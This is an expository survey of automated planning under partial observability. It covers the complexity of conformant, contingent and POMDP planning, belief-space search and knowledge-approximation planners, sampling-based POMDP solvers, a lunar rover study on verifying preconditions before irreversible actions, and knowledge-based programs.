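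### A plan that must be right about every cell

Proving that conformant planning is as hard as any problem in EXPSPACE requires translating every computation that uses exponential memory into a planning problem with a short description. Haslum and Jonsson did this through an intermediate problem about patterns in text. Rintanen's more direct proof starts from a Turing machine, the standard simple model of a computer, in which a head moves along a tape of cells and reads and writes one symbol at a time by fixed rules. In the proof for classical planning, the tape is short enough for every cell to have its own fluents, but a tape with 2ⁿ cells would need too many fluents for a short description.

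Rintanen's planning problem represents only one tape cell, the watched cell. Its fluents encode the machine's internal state, the head's position, and the watched cell's position and symbol. Positions are in binary, so a tape of 1,024 cells needs only ten fluents for each position. Any cell may be the watched one, and the agent cannot find out which.

Each action stands for one step of the machine and includes a claim about the symbol under the head, such as "the head reads 1, so it writes 0 and moves right". A false claim makes the action impossible if the head is at the watched cell, but goes unchecked anywhere else.

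Suppose a plan contains a false claim about cell 612. From most initial states the false claim does no harm, because some other cell is being watched. But from the initial state in which cell 612 is watched, the action is impossible and the plan fails. A conformant plan has to work from every initial state, so it cannot contain a false claim about any cell. A successful plan is therefore an accurate record of the machine's whole computation, ending with the machine accepting its input, and such a plan exists if and only if the machine accepts.

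For contingent planning, Rintanen simulates an alternating Turing machine. The machine's next move is chosen either by the plan or by an action with several possible outcomes, in which case the plan branches on the observed result. A plan with loops could count as successful even where the machine would never accept, so Rintanen makes the plan count its steps. The count can have exponentially many binary digits, so the problem again stores only one of them. The agent doesn't know which one, so the plan must get every digit right.

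### Success with a given probability

The standard model for planning with probabilities is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it as ⟨S, A, T, R, Ω, O⟩:

- S, A and Ω are finite sets of states, actions and observations.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that doing a in state s leads to state s′.
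- R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for doing a in s.
- O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o after a has led to s′.

The model has no separate class of sensing actions. Every action may change the state, and every action yields an observation, however uninformative. If the agent's belief distribution is b, and it does a and observes o, its new degree of belief in s′ is:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × (the sum over all s of T(s, a, s′) × b(s)) / (the probability of observing o after doing a, given b)

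This combines the two calculations that Bacchus and colleagues' robot used, one for moves and one for readings.

Kaelbling and colleagues describe a corridor of four squares in a row, with the goal in the third. The agent can see only whether it is at the goal. A move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way otherwise, and a move into an end wall leaves the agent where it is. The agent starts out equally likely to be in squares 1, 2 and 4. If it moves east and does not find the goal, its degrees of belief in those squares become 0.100, 0.450 and 0.450. After a second such move they are 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736. The knowledge state is {1, 2, 4} throughout, while the belief distribution changes with each move. With four states there are only 15 possible knowledge states, one for each non-empty set of states, but infinitely many belief distributions.

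If a POMDP's rewards are replaced with a set of goal states, one can ask whether some plan reaches a goal state with probability at least c. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that this question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every POMDP, however long it runs. Rintanen notes that the question is undecidable for every fixed c strictly between 0 and 1, even if the agent observes nothing.

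The proof in *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) starts from a two-counter machine, a simple computer whose memory consists of two whole numbers. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary machine of this kind will halt. The proof turns each machine into a POMDP with a single observation, so the agent learns nothing as it acts. If the machine halts, some sequence of actions, repeated often enough, succeeds with probability above c; otherwise, no sequence does. An algorithm for the planning question would therefore also decide whether the machine halts, so no such algorithm can exist.

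Trying longer and longer plans does not solve this problem. A program that did so would eventually find a plan with a success probability above c if one existed. Otherwise it would run forever, because no general rule gives a plan length beyond which further searching is pointless.

Asking for a rough answer does not help either. According to *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (2014), the problem remains undecidable even when the best success probability is guaranteed to be close to 0 or 1. For example, no algorithm can always tell whether some plan succeeds with probability at least 0.99 or every plan succeeds with probability at most 0.01, even given that one of these is true.

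Deciding whether a plan can succeed with certainty is different because the exact probabilities don't matter. The planner needs to know only which outcomes are possible, so it can track the set of possible states instead of a probability distribution over them, and there are finitely many such sets. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) proves that deciding whether a POMDP's goal can be reached with probability 1 is EXP-complete. This agrees with Rintanen's 2-EXP result because the paper's problem descriptions list every state, making them exponentially longer than Rintanen's descriptions of the same problems, which list only the fluents.

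An agent may be able to get as close to certainty as it likes without being able to guarantee success. Suppose the treasure hunter in Lespérance and colleagues' example may open only one of the two doors. It has a sensor that picks the right door nine times in ten, with independent errors, and can use it as often as it likes. Once one door is ahead by three readings, the odds in its favour are 729 to 1. More readings can raise the odds further, but the agent could still choose the wrong door. Rintanen remarks in *Conditional Planning in the Discrete Belief Space* that if success must be certain, an observation that might be wrong is no more useful than no observation.

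*Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) lists the general results for these standards of success. The results below are for POMDPs that list every state, with the easy case from Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger added.

| Can the agent reach the goal ... | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| with some positive probability? | easy: check whether any chain of possible transitions leads there |
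| with probability 1? | EXP-complete |
| with probability arbitrarily close to 1? | undecidable |
| with what probability at best, even approximately? | undecidable |

### Limits on time and cost

A finite horizon, which limits the number of steps, makes all these questions decidable because a program can calculate the success probability of each of the finitely many plans. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* established that the finite-horizon problem is PSPACE-complete for POMDPs that list every state. For descriptions in terms of fluents, with horizons that may be exponentially long, Rintanen cites results by Martin Mundhenk and colleagues showing that the problem is EXP-complete if the agent observes everything and EXPSPACE-complete if it observes some things. If the agent observes nothing, the problem is complete for NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can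 check in exponential time. With partial or no observation, the problem is no harder than planning for certain success, and probably easier, because the horizon excludes doubly exponential plans. However, a finite horizon gives a weaker answer, since finding no good plan within 100 steps does not rule out a longer one.

Discounting has a similar effect for rewards. Each step multiplies the value of later rewards by a factor γ below 1. If γ is 0.9, everything the agent earns after the first 100 steps adds less than 0.003 per cent of the largest possible total. A program can therefore ignore the distant future and approximate the best value as closely as anyone wants. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) note in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* that the remaining difficulty is then scale.

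How hard it is to decide whether a plan can stay within a cost limit depends on whether the limit applies to the average or the worst case. Rintanen, in *Complexity of Conditional Planning under Partial Observability and Infinite Executions*, considers requirements such as "any ten consecutive actions must cost no more than N". A designer can encode this in the planning problem by adding fluents for the last ten costs and forbidding any action that would break the limit. The plan meets the requirement if each execution does, so a program can check executions separately. An average depends on all executions together and on the probability of each, and limiting it makes the problem undecidable again. Rintanen also proves that planning to keep a condition true forever, or to return to a goal again and again, is no harder in general than planning to reach a goal once. Deciding whether a plan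 exists for a robot that must keep fetching the mail is therefore in the same class, 2-EXP, as deciding whether one exists for a robot that must fetch it once.

### What the worst case means in practice

All these results concern the hardest problems expressible in a given language. They rule out a program that solves every problem quickly, but they do not show that the problems people care about are hard. *All PSPACE-complete Planning Problems are Equal* (Bäckström and Jonsson, 2011) observes that most of the standard test problems for classical planners are either solvable in polynomial time or NP-complete, meaning roughly that a proposed solution is easy to check but may be hard to find. One reason for the gap is that the language allows problems whose shortest plans are exponentially long, and many applications never produce such problems. If plans must have polynomial length, classical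 planning drops to NP-complete, and Haslum and Jonsson show that conformant planning drops to PSPACE. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk) proves that, with probabilities, deciding whether some short fixed sequence of actions succeeds often enough is complete for the class NP^PP. Roughly, a program could guess the sequence but would still have to compute its probability of success.

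Bylander found that classical planning stays PSPACE-complete even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects. It can be solved in polynomial time if actions have no preconditions, or if each has one effect and never requires a fluent to be false. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) studied actions with one precondition and one effect in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*, when the exact difficulty of that case was still unknown. They searched by computer for the problems whose shortest plans are longest. With five fluents, the longest of these shortest plans has 29 actions, and with six it has 39, although six fluents allow 64 states. Completing the search for six fluents took about two weeks on one processor core.

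Conformant planning also drops to PSPACE if every action has definite effects and depends on the state only through its precondition. Haslum and Jonsson prove the same for problems in which each fluent is always either known or independent of all the others. Son and Baral's approximation, which marks each fluent as true, false or unknown, can represent every knowledge state that arises in such problems.

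*Bounded Branching and Modalities in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Bonet, 2006) shows that limiting the number of times a plan may branch lowers the complexity of contingent planning from 2-EXP to EXPSPACE. For an agent that can observe everything, the same limit raises the complexity from EXP to EXPSPACE, because the agent must act between branches as if it could see nothing. Goals about knowledge can make planning harder still. In the game Mastermind, a player guesses a secret code and learns after each guess how close it was. Bonet considers a version where the player must choose all the guesses in advance. With three positions and three colours, three fixed guesses are enough to reveal any code. A planner for such problems has to track every knowledge state the player might end up in, so it works with sets of sets of states. Bonet proves that such planning is complete for 2-EXPSPACE, the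 class of problems solvable with doubly exponential memory.

Restricting POMDPs can make an undecidable problem solvable. Fijalkow and colleagues study POMDPs in which the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state, so an agent that once knows the state never loses track of it. The treasure problem with the unreliable sensor is an example, because the treasure doesn't move. They give an algorithm that approximates the best probability of success in any such POMDP to any desired accuracy. Asadi and colleagues instead require that whenever the agent enters a state, it has some chance of learning exactly which state it is in, like a robot whose satellite positioning works intermittently. Approximating the best probability then takes at most exponential time.

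## How do planning programs find plans that include sensing?

Planning with sensing is extremely hard in the worst case, but many practical problems are easier, and planners take advantage of this in several ways. Some search directly through knowledge states, some record only part of what the agent knows, and others translate the problem into one that an ordinary planner can solve. Planners that also use probabilities usually rely on sampling.

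### Searching through knowledge states

Bonet and Geffner (2000), in *Planning with Incomplete Information as Heuristic Search in Belief Space*, search through knowledge states the way an ordinary planner searches through states. A knowledge state is the set of states the agent considers possible, and the agent may perform an action only if it is possible in every state in the set. An ordinary action turns the set into one new set, while a sensing action splits it into smaller sets, one for each possible observation. A plan is complete when every branch ends in a set whose states all satisfy the goal. If the agent only wants to find out whether a door is open, a branch may end in any set where the door is open in every state or closed in every state.

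For a robot that wants the door open and can look or press the button, the search tree is small:

```
{open, closed}
├── press ──> {open, closed}          (nothing gained)
└── look
    ├── sees it open ────> {open}     (goal)
    └── sees it closed ──> {closed}
                           └── press ──> {open}   (goal)
```

Let V(b) be the lowest worst-case cost of reaching the goal from knowledge state b. It is 0 if every member of b satisfies the goal. Otherwise:

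V(b) = the minimum, over all possible actions a, of cost(a) + the largest V(b′) among the sets b′ that a might lead to

If each action costs 1, V({closed}) is 1 and V({open, closed}) is 1 + max(0, 1) = 2.

Larger problems have too many sets to calculate V for all of them, so the program needs an estimate of V to find promising ones. Bonet and Geffner calculate the cost of reaching the goal from each state in the set as if the agent could see everything, then take the highest of these costs. For {open, closed} this gives 1, which is too low because it leaves out the cost of looking. But the estimate is never too high, so the standard search algorithm A* can use it to find the lowest-cost conformant plan.

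A* doesn't handle plans that branch. For those, the program repeatedly simulates the agent, always choosing the action that seems to need the fewest steps to reach the goal and correcting its estimates as it goes. At {open, closed}, pressing seems to take 1 + 1 = 2 steps, and so does looking. If the program tries pressing first, it raises its estimate for {open, closed} to 2, and the agent ends up in the same set. Pressing now seems to take 3 steps and looking still 2, so the program chooses looking. Without the correction, it might keep choosing pressing forever.

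This estimate is least helpful when the agent most needs information. It is 1 both for a robot that knows the door is closed and for one that doesn't know whether it is open. To calculate the estimate, the program must also list the states. Bonet and Geffner considered this practical for up to about 100,000 states, but 17 fluents give more than that. Other planners store sets of states as compact diagrams instead of listing their members, but some sets have no compact diagram.

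Planners still search in this way. *Motion Generation With Environmental Constraints* (2026) applies this search to robots that reduce their uncertainty by touching things. The possible contact readings split the knowledge state into parts, and each part is a new planning problem. Once the planner has connected one part to the goal, it treats that part as another goal for the others, so it doesn't have to plan the rest of the route again. To limit branching, it assumes that the robot always senses contact correctly. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) applies a similar search to software agents that cannot tell whether an operation went through. Its planner looks a limited number of steps ahead and replans after each step, which does not guarantee that the agent will finish the task.

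### Recording only part of what the agent knows

Son and Baral's approximations mark each fluent as true, false or unknown instead of using sets of states. Son and Baral prove that these approximations are sound, so anything an agent concludes from them also follows from the full knowledge state. But the agent may miss some conclusions, and how many it misses depends on how the program updates the marks.

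In the simplest version, the program considers each effect separately. Suppose the designer has written two effects for kicking a door, one that opens it if it is locked and one that opens it if it is unlocked. If the robot doesn't know whether the door is locked, the program can't establish that either effect will occur, so it marks whether the door is open after the kick as unknown. A second version tries every combination of values for the unknown fluents and keeps only the results that are the same for all of them. It correctly concludes that the door is open, but with 20 unknown fluents it has to try about a million combinations.

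The second version reduces its results to separate marks after every action. The third does so only when the agent is about to sense something, but even this can be too early. Suppose a powered door is closed, and a robot doesn't know whether the power is on. It presses "open", checks the power and presses "close". The door will be closed either way, because if the power is off it never moved. But before the power check, the program marks the door as unknown and loses the information that it can be open only if the power is on. If the power turns out to be off, the robot no longer knows that the door is closed.

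Separate marks also cannot represent a fact of the form "p or q", such as "at least one of the two doors is open". So when the robot finds the first door closed, the second stays marked as unknown. If the robot can look at the second door, its plan will include an unnecessary look. If it can't, the planner will find no safe plan, even though one exists.

Petrick and Bacchus, in *A Knowledge-Based Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information and Sensing*, recover some of these conclusions. Their planner, PKS, keeps four databases:

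- facts that the agent knows to be true or false
- facts whose truth the agent will have found out by this point in the plan
- quantities whose value it will have found out by then
- lists of facts of which exactly one is true

The last database helps with the two doors only if the robot knows that exactly one is open.

| What the robot knows before it finds door 1 closed | Full knowledge state | True, false or unknown | PKS |
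|---|---|---|---|
| At least one door is open | door 2 is open | door 2 unknown | door 2 unknown |
| Exactly one door is open | door 2 is open | door 2 unknown | door 2 is open |

The second and third databases come from *Modeling an Agent's Incomplete Knowledge during Planning and Execution* (Bacchus and Petrick, 1998). When a planner adds an action that lists the files in a directory, it can't tell which files the agent will find, but it can tell that the agent will know which files are there. If the agent will know whether a fact is true, PKS can branch the plan on that fact. It makes two copies of its databases, adds the fact to one and its negation to the other, and plans separately from each. When it isn't branching, PKS adds actions whose preconditions the agent will know to be true. It continues until the agent will know on every branch that it has reached the goal.

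A designer can sometimes add a rule to make up for what PKS's databases cannot store. For example, if a robot drops an unbroken box that may be fragile, the box will break if and only if it is fragile. The databases cannot store this connection, so the designer adds the rule that an object that has been dropped and is broken must be fragile. The rule is safe because the robot only drops objects it knows to be unbroken.

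Petrick and Bacchus tested the planner PKS in 2002 on a 450 MHz computer. In one problem, one of 100 packages contains a bomb, and dunking a package in a toilet makes it safe. Each dunk clogs the toilet until someone flushes it, and any of the 60 toilets may be clogged at the start. This gives more than 2⁶⁰ possible initial states, but PKS found a plan in 11.5 seconds. It did not have to consider where the bomb was, because the only way to know that every package is safe is to dunk them all. Finding a plan to open a safe with 100 possible combinations took 863 seconds. That fell to 0.34 seconds after Petrick and Bacchus added two preconditions, which stopped the planner from dialling a combination already known to be wrong or dialling again when it could branch on whether the safe was open. These problems suit PKS because they need little reasoning about separate cases. Published times for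 its closest competitor covered only small versions of the problems, so the results do not show which planner was better on large ones.

Petrick and Levesque identified conditions under which recording only individual facts loses no information. In the simplest case, whenever the agent initially knows "p or q", it also knows p or knows q, each sensing action reveals individual facts, and the effects of ordinary actions do not depend on any fluent. If effects do depend on fluents, the agent can come to know "p or q" after an action without knowing either part. For example, if a robot presses "open" without knowing whether the power is on, it then knows that the door is open or the power is off. For such actions, Petrick and Levesque therefore need a stronger condition that also covers what the agent initially knows about the future.

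### Translating the problem for an ordinary planner

A planner can treat "known to be open" and "known to be closed" as fluents. The agent can always tell what it knows, so a problem stated in these terms is fully observable. For the door, pressing makes "known open" true if "known closed" was true, and vice versa. Looking makes one of the two true, but the planner cannot predict which.

One way to deal with this is to treat looking as an action with two possible outcomes and use a planner for fully observable problems with such actions, which returns the whole branching plan. Another is to split looking into two actions, "look and find the door open" and "look and find the door closed", and let a classical planner choose between them. The planner chooses the first because the robot is then already at the goal. If the robot instead finds the door closed, the program records this and plans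 again from "known closed". The new plan is to press.

*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares planners that guess and replan. The K-replanner, which Bonet and Geffner introduced in 2011, makes optimistic guesses while planning, but the agent must verify an action's preconditions before performing it. With FF-Replan, from 2007, the agent acts on the guesses without verifying them. This is dangerous with Son and Baral's high-security door, which jams if the agent pushes it while it is locked.

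Translation only doubles the number of fluents, so a planner can use fast classical methods on large problems. But because it marks separately whether each fact is known, it still can't record that "p or q" is true when the agent doesn't know which. If "p or q" never changes, a designer can add a rule that links the two facts, such as "if door 1 is known to be closed, door 2 is known to be open".

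Wertheim and Brafman (2025), in *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics*, observe that a robot that optimistically replans from a single assumed state "has no motivation to seek information actively". A planner that must verify preconditions does plan to sense, but because it chooses which result to assume for each observation, it may prefer a plan that works only if the robot is very lucky. Guarantees that such planners reach the goal also depend on accurate initial information, actions with definite effects and the absence of dead ends, which are states from which the agent can no longer reach the goal.

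### Planning with probabilities

Most contingent planners assume that observations are accurate. If sensors err, or if it matters which outcomes are likely, the planner needs a POMDP. Suppose the robot earns 10 if the door ends up open, looking and pressing cost 1 each, and forcing the door costs 1.5. With p for the probability that the door is closed, the plans worth considering are these:

| Plan | Reward if open | Reward if closed | Average reward | Best if p is |
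|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 10 − 10p | below 0.11 |
| Look, then press if closed | 9 | 8 | 9 − p | between 0.11 and 0.5 |
| Force the door | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 | between 0.5 and 0.95 |
| Press once | −1 | 9 | −1 + 10p | above 0.95 |

A plan's average reward weights its reward in each state by the probability of that state, so it is a linear function of the belief distribution. The value function, which gives the best average reward for each belief distribution, is the maximum of these linear functions:

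V(b) = the largest value, over all plans, of the sum over states s of b(s) × (the plan's reward from s)

A program can therefore store the value function as a list of plans, each with one number per state, although there are infinitely many belief distributions. The list can grow quickly. To plan one step further ahead, the program combines each action with every way of assigning an existing plan to each observation. Three actions, two observations and four existing plans give 3 × 4² = 48 new plans. The next step gives 6,912, and the one after that gives more than 143 million. The program can discard plans that are not best for any belief distribution, but identifying those plans also takes time.

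Point-based methods choose a limited number of belief distributions and keep only the best plan for each, so the list of plans stays short however far ahead the program looks. One such method, HSVI, calculates upper and lower bounds on the value of each distribution and uses them to decide where to search next, as Schutz, You and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Finite-State Controller Based Offline Solver for Deterministic POMDPs*. Another, SARSOP, concentrates on distributions that the agent could reach by acting optimally. Both need the probability of every transition and observation, and they evaluate every stored plan in every state, so they struggle with large state spaces.

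Schutz and colleagues developed DetMCVI for problems in which only the initial state is uncertain, such as a robot crossing a forest without knowing which paths are blocked. DetMCVI builds a graph in which each node is an action and each outgoing link is an observation that leads to the next node. To add a node, it tries each action in every state the robot considers possible and groups the states by the observation they would produce. It then links each observation to the existing node that works best for that group, so different branches can share the rest of their plans. Because each action has a definite effect, a single simulated run from a state shows exactly how well the plan performs from there. DetMCVI reached the goal more often than earlier methods for such problems.

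Methods like these work out a full policy before the robot starts. In large problems it is usually more practical to choose one action at a time. POMCP, which David Silver and Joel Veness published in 2010, does this by simulation:

1. It picks a state at random from the current belief distribution.
2. It simulates actions from that state, favouring those that did well in earlier simulations but also trying others. Each sequence of actions and observations has its own node in a tree.
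3. When it leaves the part of the tree it has already built, it continues with a simple default policy, and then adds the total reward to the averages of the actions it tried.
4. After many simulations, the agent performs the action with the highest average. The program keeps the simulated states that fit the real observation as its new approximate belief distribution.

POMCP needs a simulator but no table of probabilities. *POrTAL* (2025) notes that POMCP converges to an optimal policy but spends a lot of effort in unexplored parts of the tree because it has nothing to guide it there. DESPOT (2013) searches only a fixed sample of scenarios and uses upper and lower bounds to skip unpromising branches. Planners can also save work by merging nodes with similar belief distributions, an idea that *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (2025) develops.

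One of the strongest current planners of this type is VOPP, which Hoerger, Sudrajat and Kurniawati (2025) present in *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning*. Earlier planners are hard to run in parallel because finding the best action so far in each simulation depends on the results of the others. VOPP instead gives each action a preference Ψ(a) and chooses it with probability proportional to exp(ηΨ(a)), where η is a constant. It calculates the value of a node from the same preferences, as (1/η) log Σ exp(ηΨ(a)). A graphics processor can then advance up to 60,000 simulations together, one step at a time.

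Hoerger and colleagues compared four planners on a laptop. In the navigation problem, a robot crosses a partly unknown map of 13 × 13 cells, with about 3.6 × 10³⁹ possible states. In the rock problem, two robots on a 20 × 20 grid use an unreliable sensor to decide which of 20 rocks to sample. This problem has about 168 billion states and 625 actions. The table shows average rewards over 200 trials for two limits on planning time per step.

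| Planner | Navigation, 0.01 s | Navigation, 1 s | Rocks, 0.01 s | Rocks, 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOPP | 8.8 | 11.9 | 31.1 | 58.8 |
| HyP-DESPOT (a parallel DESPOT) | 3.1 | 9.3 | 14.3 | 47.9 |
| DESPOT | 0.3 | 8.7 | 10.4 | 20.9 |
| POMCP | −2.1 | −0.5 | −588.3 | 6.7 |

On the rock problem, VOPP did better with 0.05 seconds per step than HyP-DESPOT did with one second. With 50 rocks, a 50 × 50 grid and 3,025 actions, VOPP averaged 45.1, while the other three programs crashed. Some of its lead over DESPOT and POMCP comes from hardware, since those two ran only on the main processor, but HyP-DESPOT used the graphics processor as well. *VOiLA* (2026) still describes VOPP's performance as state of the art.

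Other recent planners use neural networks to guide the search, and these can lose the same kind of information as separate marks do. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026) gives an example with two belief distributions over two cells. In one, exactly one cell is occupied, and in the other, either both are or neither is. Each cell is occupied with probability 1/2 in both cases, so a planner that stored only these probabilities could not distinguish the two distributions, and would simulate states that the agent had already ruled out. The paper's planner gives its networks a representation of the belief distribution that includes connections like the one between these cells.

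### Four assumptions that fail on the Moon

Huang and colleagues simulated a rover that maintains an uncrewed base near the Moon's south pole. In one mission, a power unit keeps tripping because a module inside it has failed. The inventory lists a spare, but the spare doesn't work. Another unit has working modules, but it is switched on, and removing one would permanently damage its connector, so the rover needs permission from Earth. A reply takes about five minutes, and Earth will soon set below the horizon.

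Contingent planners usually assume that the agent's initial information is correct, but here the inventory is wrong. Huang and colleagues keep the inventory separate from trusted facts such as surveyed locations. The planner may use an inventory entry as a guess, but the rover does not count it as known until its own sensors confirm it.

Actions are also unreliable. In the simulation, only 84.7 per cent of actions had all their intended effects. After each action, the program uses sensor measurements to judge whether each intended effect is verified, refuted or unverified. If an effect is unverified, the program marks the fluent as unknown, even if its value was known before. The rover's knowledge state marks each fluent separately as true, false or unknown, so it has the same limits as Son and Baral's approximations.

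The usual definition also treats sensing as instantaneous, but reading an item's serial plate takes the rover 5.7 seconds. A request to Earth takes 308.5 seconds and must start early enough for the reply to arrive before Earth sets. The program looks for the set of sensing actions that uses the fewest resources and would settle every unknown precondition in time. If no such set exists, the rover stops. Huang and colleagues prove that in this case no method that waits for verified knowledge could perform the blocked action during the rest of the mission.

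The damaged connector is a dead end because the rover cannot repair it. AKR therefore has different rules for reversible and irreversible actions. The rover may perform a reversible action unless it knows that a precondition is false, but it may perform an irreversible one only if it knows that all the preconditions are true. For example, it may reach for a spare in a slot that might be empty, since a failed attempt wastes only a few seconds, but it must know that it has permission before it removes a module.

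In the rover simulation, Huang and colleagues compared AKR with the rules of the K-replanner and FF-Replan, using the same language model as the planner for all three. In a simpler simulation with a conventional search planner, they counted hazardous actions, which are irreversible actions performed when a precondition is false.

| | AKR | K-replanner's rule | FF-Replan's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
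| Successful rover runs, out of 27 | 25 | 25 | 24 |
| Median mission time | 991 s | 1,098 s | 801 s |
| Simpler trials with a hazardous action, if sensors are accurate | none | none | about 7% |

Checking everything can also leave the rover stuck. Under the K-replanner's rule, the rover sometimes could not find out what it was holding, because it needed an empty gripper to read a serial plate but could put the item down only on a shelf it knew to be free. AKR lets it try a shelf that may be occupied. AKR took longer than FF-Replan's rule mostly because the rover had to get into position to look. In one delivery, a 5.7-second reading took more than eight minutes in all because the rover had already picked up the cargo and had to put it back first.

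The proof that AKR never performs a hazardous action holds for any planner, but requires the sensors to be right whenever they give a definite answer. In the rover simulation, 0.72 per cent of sensor values were wrong. In the simpler trials, AKR performed no hazardous actions at error rates of up to 2 per cent, but at 10 per cent it performed hazardous actions in 4 of 1,000 trials.

Classifying actions as reversible does not remove every dead end, because the classification is based only on an action's intended effects. Picking something up counts as reversible, but the rover sometimes dropped what it was carrying and could not pick it up from the ground. This ended five of AKR's 58 rover runs.

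## Should a plan branch on what is observed or on what is known?

A contingent plan for the door might be "look at the door; if you see that it is closed, press the button". To follow it, an agent only has to compare its latest reading with the plan. The plan could instead say "if you know that the door is closed, press the button", which applies however the agent came to know this. A knowledge-based program has tests of this second kind. It can be far shorter than a plan that branches on observations, but the agent has to work out what it knows at each test.

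### From distributed computing to robots

Knowledge-based programs come from distributed computing, where several computers work together and each has only part of the information. A designer can write "resend the message until you know that it has arrived" before deciding how the computer will learn this.

Halpern's *A Note on Knowledge-Based Programs and Specifications* compares two programs that each repeat one instruction forever. The first repeats "if x = 0, add 1 to y", and the second repeats "if you know that x = 0, add 1 to y". If the agent can see x, the two programs do the same thing. If x is hidden and could be any whole number from 0 up, an agent running the second program never adds to y, even when x is 0. If x is hidden but could only ever be 0, the agent always knows that x = 0, so y grows forever. The agent sees the same things at the start in both hidden cases, but it acts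 differently because the possible values of x are different.

This can make a program circular. Suppose only the agent can switch on a lamp, and its program tells it to do so if it knows that the lamp will never be on. If the agent leaves the lamp off forever, it knows that the lamp will never be on, so it should have switched it on. If it switches the lamp on, it didn't know that, so it should have left the lamp off. No behaviour fits the program. If the test is instead whether the agent knows that the lamp will be on at some time, both behaviours fit. *Knowledge-based programs* (Fagin, Halpern, Moses and colleagues, 1997) gives a condition that guarantees that exactly one behaviour fits. Planning avoids the problem if the tests concern only the present state of the world, because what the agent knows then depends only on its initial knowledge, its actions and its readings so far.

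Reiter added knowledge tests to Golog, but they could refer only to what the agent knows now. Claßen and Lakemeyer (2006), in *Foundations for Knowledge-Based Programs using ES*, also allow tests of what the agent would know after an action. In their example, a robot knows that a box is in room 1 or room 2. Under its program, the robot looks in room 1 if it does not know where the box is but knows that looking there would reveal the location. This condition is true because if the robot finds that the box is not in room 1, it will know that the box is in room 2.

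Such tests, like other questions in the logic ES, reduce to first-order questions. No algorithm can answer every first-order question, so a robot might reach a test and never determine which branch to take. Later work on the size of these programs therefore uses a finite number of true-or-false fluents, so that a computer can evaluate every test.

### Repairing three components

Lang and Zanuttini (2013), in *Knowledge-Based Programs as Plans*, describe a machine with three components. The agent can test a component, which reveals whether it works, or repair it, which makes it work. At the start, the agent knows two things: component 1 works if and only if components 2 and 3 both work, and at least one of components 2 and 3 is broken. The program applies the same rule to each component in turn:

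1. If you do not know whether the component works, test it.
2. If you know that it is broken, repair it.

Three letters represent each state, one per component, with W for working and B for broken. The initial constraints leave three possible states: BBB, BBW and BWB.

| What the agent does | Knowledge state afterwards |
|---|---|
| nothing yet | BBB, BBW, BWB |
| repairs 1 | WBB, WBW, WWB |
| tests 2 and finds it working | WWB |
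| then repairs 3 | WWW |
| *or* tests 2 and finds it broken | WBB, WBW |
| then repairs 2 | WWB, WWW |
| then tests 3 and finds it working | WWW |
| *or* tests 3 and finds it broken | WWB |
| then repairs 3 | WWW |

The agent never tests component 1, since it is broken in all three initial states. If component 2 works, the agent doesn't test component 3 either, because only WWB is left. The equivalent plan that branches only on fresh observations is:

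```
repair 1
test 2
├── works ───> repair 3
└── broken ──> repair 2
               test 3
               ├── works ───> stop
               └── broken ──> repair 3
```

This plan includes the instruction to repair component 3 if component 2 works, but not the reason for it. The plan's writer had already derived the instruction from the constraints. An agent with no initial information that followed the same plan would still end up with three working components, but it might repair components 1 and 3 when they already worked. With the knowledge-based program, that agent would test each component first.

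Lang and Zanuttini prove that such a translation always exists for a program that is sure to finish from a given initial knowledge state. The translator simulates the program while tracking the knowledge state. At each sensing action it creates a branch for every possible result, and at each knowledge test it works out the answer and keeps only the instructions that apply. An ordinary program needs no translation into a knowledge-based one, because "if you have just seen that the component is broken" is a special case of a test of knowledge. A problem therefore has a knowledge-based solution if and only if it has an ordinary one. Rintanen's result for contingent planning implies that deciding whether it has either is 2-EXP-complete.

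### Why the ordinary plan can be much larger

The translated plan for three components is short, but some translations are very large. Lang and Zanuttini prove this for programs without loops by using 3SAT, a standard problem in logic. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each containing three conditions, at least one of which must hold, such as "x₁ is true, x₂ is false or x₅ is true". The problem is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied. 3SAT is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly.

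Zanuttini, Lang and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge-Based Programs as Succinct Policies for Partially Observable Domains*, give a cleaner version of the proof. They turn 3SAT into a planning problem in which the agent can set the variables but cannot see them. It can also sense whether any given clause is in the formula. With 20 variables there are 9,120 possible clauses. At the end the agent must declare the formula satisfiable or unsatisfiable. "Satisfiable" is correct only if the variables' current values satisfy the formula. "Unsatisfiable" is correct only if their initial values did not, and since the agent never saw those values, it can be sure of this only if no values would satisfy the formula. This knowledge-based program solves the problem:

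1. Sense, for every possible clause, whether it is in the formula.
2. If you know that the current values do not satisfy the formula, declare it unsatisfiable and stop.
3. Otherwise, take each variable in turn. If, for all you know, it could be true and the formula satisfied, set it to true. If not, set it to false.
4. Declare the formula satisfiable.

The third instruction works because the agent knows nothing about the variables it has not yet set, except what it has read of the formula. So "For all you know, the formula could be satisfied" means that some choice of the remaining values would satisfy it. With 20 variables, the agent takes at most 9,141 actions.

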